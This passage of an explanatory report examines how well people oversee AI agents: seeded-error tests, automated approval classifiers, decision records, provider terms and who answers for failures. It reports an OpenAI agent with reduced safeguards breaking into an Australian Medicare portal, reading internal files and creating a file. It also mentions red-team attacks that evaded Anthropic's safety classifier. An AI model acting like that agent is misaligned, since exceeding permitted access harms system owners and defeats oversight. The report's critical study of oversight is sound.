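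Seeding more errors would also make the test less realistic. The reviewers open 120 payments a day. Seeding five errors a day would produce 100 results in 20 working days, but about 4% of the payments they open would be seeded errors, far more than the real error rate. This might make the reviewers more alert than usual. Seeding one error a day would affect their alertness less, but collecting 100 results would take 100 working days.

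The total can also hide a serious weakness. The reviewers might have caught all ten duplicate invoices but only two of ten forged account numbers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* sets pass-or-fail minimums for agents so that a good average can't make up for a critical failure. The payments company could likewise set a separate minimum for forged account numbers, where a miss costs the most.

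It should set a maximum for mistaken rejections too, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything.

### Deception, gaming and unrealistic errors

Seeded errors deceive reviewers, and some will reasonably resent that. They may feel that their employer is trying to trap them, especially if one bad afternoon affects their pay. The company can reduce the deception by telling reviewers beforehand that it uses seeded errors, what it records and who sees the results, while keeping the timing secret. Knowing about the test may make reviewers more careful, so the measured catch rate may be somewhat too high, but that seems acceptable for the sake of honesty. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and most still approved the dangerous command.

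The company should use the results to improve how the work is done before using them to penalize reviewers. If both reviewers miss most forged account numbers, the screen probably shows the account number in the wrong place or leaves out the old number. Punishing reviewers for misses would encourage them to reject anything unusual, and the company would pay its suppliers late.

The tests also shouldn't harm other people. A seeded invoice shouldn't make a real supplier look like a fraudster, and the company shouldn't alter a real job applicant's file, because the change could affect the decision. An invented applicant is safer, as long as no real applicant loses an interview as a result.

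Reviewers can also learn to recognise the test. A seeded invoice may have no matching email in the archive, or its number may be out of sequence. If the company inserts exactly one error a day, a reviewer who finds it at ten o'clock knows there won't be another that day. The number of errors should therefore vary, and some days should have none. Colleagues may also warn each other, so two reviewers shouldn't get the same error in the same week.

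If the result reflects on the finance manager, she has her own reason to make the test easy by choosing errors that anyone would catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 75% of the hidden defects in one task but only 8% in another, so whoever picks the errors largely determines the score. Someone who isn't responsible for the payments process should write the errors and try them out on a few experienced people first.

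Realistic test errors are hard to write because past incidents include only the errors somebody eventually noticed, and a fraudster will try something new. If repeat review keeps finding kinds of error that were never in the test, the company should add them to the test and stop relying on the old score.

### Ben Green's critique of oversight rules

If reviewers do poorly on the test, the company might need better ways to review, but Ben Green would first ask whether it should be using the system at all. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in government.

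Green argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies still make it acceptable for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. This creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors escape accountability for the harm these algorithms cause.

Suppose an agent at a benefits office recommends stopping people's payments and is wrong in 20% of cases. A caseworker has to approve each recommendation, and she catches 30% of the errors. The office still wrongly stops payments in 14% of the cases the agent recommends. The office's lawyers, who might have refused to allow the agent without a caseworker's review, agree to its use, and the office can point to her signature when a claimant complains.

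Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

One reply is that better rules can repair human oversight. Spatola shares much of Green's concern and warns that oversight can become "procedural theater", but he wants agencies to test whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. The World Economic Forum article similarly calls for a demonstrated ability to override the system. Seeded errors can supply only part of the evidence Green demands, because even if a caseworker caught 90% of them, that wouldn't show that the office should be cutting off benefits this way.

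Another reply is that Green is too pessimistic about what people can do. In the studies of agents, detection rates range from 13.6% to about 60%, depending on who reviews what and how the choice appears on the screen. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it hardly helps an agency that has never measured its own rate. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that human involvement can serve purposes other than catching errors. An agency that relies on one of these other purposes should say so and not describe the person as a safeguard against mistakes.

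### Replacing human approval with automated checks

The most radical response is to accept that people are poor at approving actions and have software do it instead. By Anthropic's figures, people would let through about 864 of every 1,000 clearly dangerous commands, and the automated check about 110. Such a difference would make it hard to defend having people approve routine commands. Anthropic also relies on the check in its own work. Willison, an independent commentator, quotes an Anthropic manager who said that almost everyone there uses auto mode.

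The advantage may not carry over to other work. Anthropic's testers and classifier judged commands that were clearly dangerous, but a forged account number looks like any other. Even for commands, the result depends on how hard someone tries to get past the check. Apollo Research, working with Anthropic, designed attacks that the classifier missed 12% of the time at first and 7% after improvements.

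Setting rules in advance is another option besides approving each action. In Yan's study, 35 participants set rules for when the agent could spend money, send messages, delete things or read private data. For each type of action, they could choose "always", "never" or "ask". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, a smaller share than participants who decided on each action individually. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, they had approved 133. Letting people write their own rules therefore doesn't help much if they leave most of the decisions for later.

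One compromise is to have software check everything and ask a person only about the most serious steps. Anthropic effectively recommends this for production changes, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). This approach relies on people reviewing better when they get fewer requests, which sounds reasonable but needs testing.

In a small test in Yan's study, a model automatically approved eight of 18 actions for 44 participants and left them to decide on the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. These participants approved 46.1% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40.3% among those who decided on all 18. The difference may be due to chance, but the shorter list produced no obvious improvement. A company that reserves human review for serious steps should therefore seed errors among those steps too.

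Testing should also cover the points when the software hands control back to the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge an unusually troublesome session that she may not have been following. Her review matters most at this point, but she is probably least prepared to do it.

Replacing the human approver with a classifier also changes who appears responsible when a dangerous command gets through. With manual approval, a company can blame the person who approved the command, even though 86% of Anthropic's testers would have approved it too. In auto mode, nobody approves the individual command, and Anthropic's article doesn't discuss who is responsible if the classifier misses a dangerous one.

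The owner of the agent is the best candidate to be held accountable. Administrators can make auto mode the default for their organisation or turn it off, so somebody decided to rely on it and can explain why. The provider should answer to that owner for how well the classifier works, since only the provider can improve it. The user still has to answer for what she asked the agent to do. For significant decisions about people, UK law doesn't let an automated check replace the human involvement that a signature was supposed to provide.

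Green's criticism also applies to automated checks. An 89% detection rate in a provider's own experiment can make a badly chosen agent look safe just as easily as a caseworker's signature can. Before the owner switches off human approval, she should run the company's seeded errors through the automated check to measure what share it detects, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. Without that figure, she isn't ready to take responsibility for the errors the check misses.

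## Recording decisions and answering for failures

An owner who takes responsibility for missed errors may have to explain, a year later, why a piece of work went ahead. By then the reviewer may have left, the provider will probably have replaced the model, and nobody will remember one payment among 100,000. The owner will have to rely on what people and software recorded at the time.

### What a record must hold

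A bare approval records who clicked and when, which usually doesn't answer the questions people ask later. The table continues the made-up payments example with a payment of $8,400 to a supplier whose bank account has changed. As before, it uses job titles instead of names.

| Later question | Bare approval | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the run, and within which limits? | No answer | Finance manager, on 3 March, up to $10,000 per payment, with the model version and the agent's permissions |
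| What did the reviewers see? | No answer | The invoice, the order, and the old and new account numbers, stored as the screen showed them |
| What did they check, and how? | "Approved, 10:47" | One compared the invoice with the order. The other phoned the number on file at 10:42, and the supplier's bookkeeper read out the new account number |
| What did they leave unchecked? | No answer | Whether the goods arrived |
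| Who let the run continue? | No answer | Operator, at 9:00, for four hours |
| What happened next? | No answer | The bank confirmed the payment at 11:05 |

The software should store a copy of the screen the reviewers saw, because a link to the supplier register would show the current account number, which may have changed since the review.

The line about the goods protects the reviewers from blame for a delivery they never claimed to have checked. It would also help the finance manager notice, after a few weeks, that nobody checks deliveries.

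The last line matters because a decision and its outcome can differ, as in the office workflows that went ahead after a rejection. Deng and colleagues therefore followed each decision through the command the agent generated, the command the software sent and the change in the business's records. An investigator with all four can look for the first point where they disagree. A list of approved but unfinished work may also help the agent. One model completed 150 of 150 approved tasks with such a list and 142 without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

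Good records take time to write. If the reviewers open 120 payments a day and spend an extra minute documenting each one, they use up all 120 of their spare minutes and the load returns to 1. Software should therefore record the limits, the screen, the times and the outcome automatically. People then need to write only what the software cannot capture, and perhaps only for the 20 daily payments to new accounts.

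Reviewers can end up filling in a compulsory note as mechanically as they click a compulsory button. A box labelled "I have checked the invoice" adds nothing to an approval. It is better to ask for a detail the reviewer could learn only by checking, such as the name of the person who answered the supplier's phone. A colleague can then call a few suppliers each month to see whether the conversations took place.

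*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording decisions. In one of its examples, an agent drafts a refund, and a reviewer raises the amount, giving goodwill as her reason. The larger sum goes to a second reviewer, and an auditor can replay the whole case weeks later. The format also distinguishes a reviewer who declined to decide from one who never answered, which many systems would record in the same way. Its digital signatures could prove who approved the refund but not whether that person read it. The format is an early draft from the company Brightbeam AI and may still change.

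### What providers' terms require

Many contracts already make the user responsible for checking an agent's work. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that providers consistently gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Under Anthropic's terms, customers use the service at their own risk, and the company's liability is capped at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.

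OpenAI promises business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored its safety features. Customers who want to rely on that promise would be wise to record their settings.

Treude thinks this division makes sense when a person closely supervises an assistant, but becomes harder to justify when an agent plans and makes many changes by itself. Developers may also see the terms only once, when they open an account. He suggests attaching responsibility to events in the work, such as starting a task, approving a plan and merging a change, so that nobody has to reconstruct it after a failure.

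### What coding tools record

Farrag and Saber took up that suggestion. They collected 121 documents, including the product documentation for four coding tools (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They compared what the documents state about nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the result.

The terms often made users responsible for checking output, yet the researchers found no documented record that would show a user had done so. The records show only that somebody committed, reviewed or merged a change. GitHub's audit log includes the submission of a review, but not what the reviewer assessed or whether they approved the change or just commented. Someone who reads a change carefully and merges it without submitting a review leaves no record of having read it. The log also keeps entries for only 180 days.

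The study distinguishes whether work can proceed without a check from whether a person performs that check. Describing people as in, on or out of the loop tends to conflate the two.

| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| The work has to wait for it | A colleague must approve a change, where the team has switched this rule on | Cursor's agent approves low-risk changes, or automated tests must pass |
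| The work can go ahead without it | The documentation advises developers to review changes before merging | An AI reviewer comments on each change |

A compulsory human check doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the work. By default, GitHub requires a person to click a button before certain automated jobs run on an agent's code, but that person can click without reading the code. Customers can also switch off or bypass 13 of the 15 compulsory checks that the researchers classified.

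Cursor's approval product belongs in the top right corner of the table. A customer sets approval criteria and a maximum risk level. The agent rates the risk of each proposed change and can approve those at or below that level, unless an AI reviewer has found something that needs a person's attention. Cursor says in its documentation that this does not replace a full code review, and its terms make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion.

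The two don't necessarily conflict, since a person can delegate a task and remain responsible for it. But it can be hard to find out afterwards who made the judgement. GitHub's log has a field that marks agents, but Cursor's automation can run under the account of whoever configured it, and the documentation doesn't make clear whether the field would mark the automation in that case. An investigator might find an approval under the name of a developer who never saw the change. In September 2026 GitHub announced that its own AI reviewer could also give approvals, though this is off by default.

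A company can avoid the confusion in its own records. In the payments example, the 280 payments that software releases each day should carry the label "released by rule", with the version of the rule and the name of whoever authorised it. Recording them as "approved" would suggest that somebody had looked at them.

Farrag and Saber's preprint has not been peer reviewed. Because it covers documents rather than conduct, it does not show that developers neglect their checks or that the missing records have harmed anyone. The case of the approving agent rests largely on one page of Cursor's documentation. A second researcher reread the tools' documentation, but the finding about missing records still needs some caution because other readers refuted five of the eight original claims that something was undocumented.

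Farrag and Saber cite a study in which researchers inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. About 5.5% of the merged ones showed no visible interaction, and a third of the rejected ones had no recorded reason. Someone may still have read these pull requests without leaving a record.

### Who should answer after a failure

After a failure, the last person to approve the work is the easiest to find because their name is in the record. Reviewers can assign responsibility more fairly by first identifying everyone who could have prevented the failure, then asking what each of them could have done at the time.

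1. List these people, from whoever chose to use the agent to whoever approved its work last. Include the provider.
2. Ask about each person's authority, information, time, competence and duty. Could she refuse or stop the work? Did she have the relevant facts, long enough to consider them and the skill to recognise the problem? Was it her job, and did she know that?
3. Wherever an answer is no, find out who set that condition and ask the same questions about that person.
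4. Reserve blame for people who had all five and still failed to do what others could reasonably expect of them. The rest may have to explain what happened, but nobody should punish them for it.

A missing condition for responsibility does not excuse the person who caused it to be missing. For example, a reviewer who skipped her training can't plead that she lacked competence. Judgments about responsibility should also rest on the record where possible, because errors look obvious in hindsight.

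Suppose a $1,900 invoice is again misread as $9,100, and the payments agent's summary lists the payment as matching the invoice. A reviewer approves it after 90 seconds, the average her workload allows. The supplier goes bankrupt before anyone notices the error, and the company loses the $7,200 overpayment.

| | Reviewer | Operator | Finance manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could reject the payment | Could stop the run | Could limit the proposals |
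| Information | The invoice was one click behind the agent's summary | The day's total looked normal | Knew the number of proposals and reviewers |
| Time | 90 seconds | Enough, but nothing prompted her to look | Several months |
| Competence | Could read an invoice | Knew how the agent worked | Could compare the workload with the hours available |
| Duty | To check each payment | To watch the run | To set limits and provide enough reviewers |

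The operator has little to answer for, but the reviewer's case is harder. Opening the invoice and comparing one number might take 20 seconds, and she could have spent less time on small payments and more on this one. If her training had warned her about the agent's summaries, she deserves some criticism. But she could not have checked everything properly, and a replacement would be in the same position. If hurried reviewers miss half of all misread amounts and the agent misreads one a day, about ten wrong payments go out in a month of 20 working days.

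The finance manager met all five conditions, so she bears more of the blame. If she had asked in writing for more reviewers and the board had refused, the board might have to answer for the failure instead. The provider should have to explain whether it knew how often the model misreads amounts and whether it told its customers, even if its terms leave the company to bear the whole loss.

An entry that recorded the 90 seconds and a copy of the screen, and not just the approval, would have identified the person who set the reviewer's workload as well as the reviewer herself.

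### The responsibility gap

The procedure might find no one who met all five conditions. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make this outcome unavoidable in some cases. People can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict, so neither is responsible, and the machine can't be either. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes no one is responsible for what they do.

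One objection is that people seldom need to predict the exact failure. Nobody could have known that the payments agent would misread that particular invoice, but anyone could have expected it to misread some among 100,000 payments. The finance manager could have prepared by setting a limit, comparing invoices with orders or slowing the agent down. People also choose to use unpredictable machines, so somebody who lets an untested agent make payments can't escape blame by saying she had no idea what it would do.

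The objection has limits. If it were enough to foresee that something might go wrong, everyone who used an agent would be to blame for everything it did. Suppose an agent passes months of careful tests and then causes harm in a way that no expert had considered. Its owner wasn't careless, so blaming her would be unfair. But her duty to answer for the agent doesn't depend on fault, so she can still be accountable for the harm.

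Farrag and Saber point out that the documents establish only some of the facts required for Matthias's argument to apply to Cursor's approving agent. The documents show that software makes the judgement, but not whether the person who set the risk level could have predicted the result.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite problem, in which the wrong person gets the blame. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she argued that when a complex automated system fails as a whole, a human in it may bear the brunt of the moral and legal responsibility, whether by accident or by design. She called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person protects the system and the company behind it.

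The reviewer with 90 seconds per payment is in this position if the company dismisses her and changes nothing else. Farrag and Saber see a similar risk when code lists the agent as author and the developer as co-author, while the contract terms make the user responsible for the code. But the user in such a contract is usually a company, so an employee suffers only if the company passes the blame on.

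The idea can also excuse too much. Almost anyone who works with a complicated machine could claim to be a crumple zone, even a reviewer who spends her shift watching films. Elish's description fits only to the extent that the person lacked control. The five questions help establish how much control she had. A person can fail at her own job and also take blame that belongs to others.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

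Both happened after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to intervene if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reported on the crash in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking because it could interfere with Uber's own system. Vasquez was looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash.

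Vasquez had the training, the authority to brake and the duty to watch the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

But the NTSB also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately and had no adequate way to keep operators attentive on long, uneventful drives. A few months earlier, the company had removed the second employee from its test cars. Managers could have checked on operators using recordings from inside the cars, but they rarely looked at them. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests.

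Of these parties, only Vasquez was prosecuted, on a charge of negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. In 2019 a prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Matthias's gap explains little here, because a developer could foresee that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, and according to the NTSB, Uber's system was not designed to consider them. Elish's idea fits better, though imperfectly, because Vasquez had more control than the term suggests and her conduct deserved criticism. But she alone faced criminal punishment for a crash that the NTSB also traced to her employer's decisions. A company that gives one person a long, dull monitoring job should expect that person's attention to drift,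 and someone must be held accountable for creating the job.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and nobody at the company noticed for almost two months. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, investigators knew at once that something had gone wrong.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read internal files and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI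 found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

Marles also described the agent's contact with other Australian sites as "entirely normal", since it obtained only public information there. A failed attempt at the health institute, reported later, shows why a record should include what an agent tries to do as well as what it achieves.

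The access took place on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), and OpenAI notified the government on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay at 84 days. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, so it was apparently unaware of it for the first 54 days, then knew for 30 days without telling the agency responsible for the portal.

OpenAI found the case by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Its records must therefore have been good enough to reveal the breach, but no person or monitoring system acted on them in June.

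A separate question about the 30 days is who at OpenAI had the authority and the duty to warn the Australians. The warning came in an email sent at 2:42 a.m. to a public inbox for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, noticed it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. The government therefore also needs to explain its delays, and whoever was supposed to detect the break-in in June needs to explain why that didn't happen.

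OpenAI said publicly that "our models took actions we did not intend", without mentioning any human decision-maker. An investigator following the procedure above would ask who let an agent with reduced safeguards use the internet, what limits that person set, and whether they had been told what similar agents had done before.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has since complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who acknowledged problems with the company's protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that disclosing such breaches is still voluntary, and that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told parliament in October they would welcome a legal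 duty to report them.

The government also ordered a rapid review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Services Australia took part in the review even though it had been slow to notice the email, and the government published the recommendations but not the findings. On 23 November, a senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Much of the timeline comes from those pages, which is a good argument for giving outsiders the power to demand records.

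On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, AI companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The review's recommendation is weaker, since it asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time. The government also plans to set up a safety regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*) and to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

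The effect of a reporting deadline will depend largely on when it starts. If it runs from the discovery of a breach, it could have removed at most 30 of the 84 days. A company that rarely checked its logs would discover few breaches and so have few to report. The law would also need to require companies to monitor agents closely enough to discover breaches in reasonable time.

OpenAI will probably face no penalty. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news report, the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The same report says companies that disclose incidents promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties in future. That seems sensible for the same reason that an operator should not suffer for stopping an agent in good faith.

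The review also recommended considering a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful activity that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. This would partly answer Matthias, because prosecutors would have to examine the company's precautions rather than prove that anyone predicted what the model did. A company would have a defence if it could show what limits it set, who approved them and that somebody was watching the run. A company might be convicted without any individual having to explain a decision, so its board would still have to find out who made the decision.
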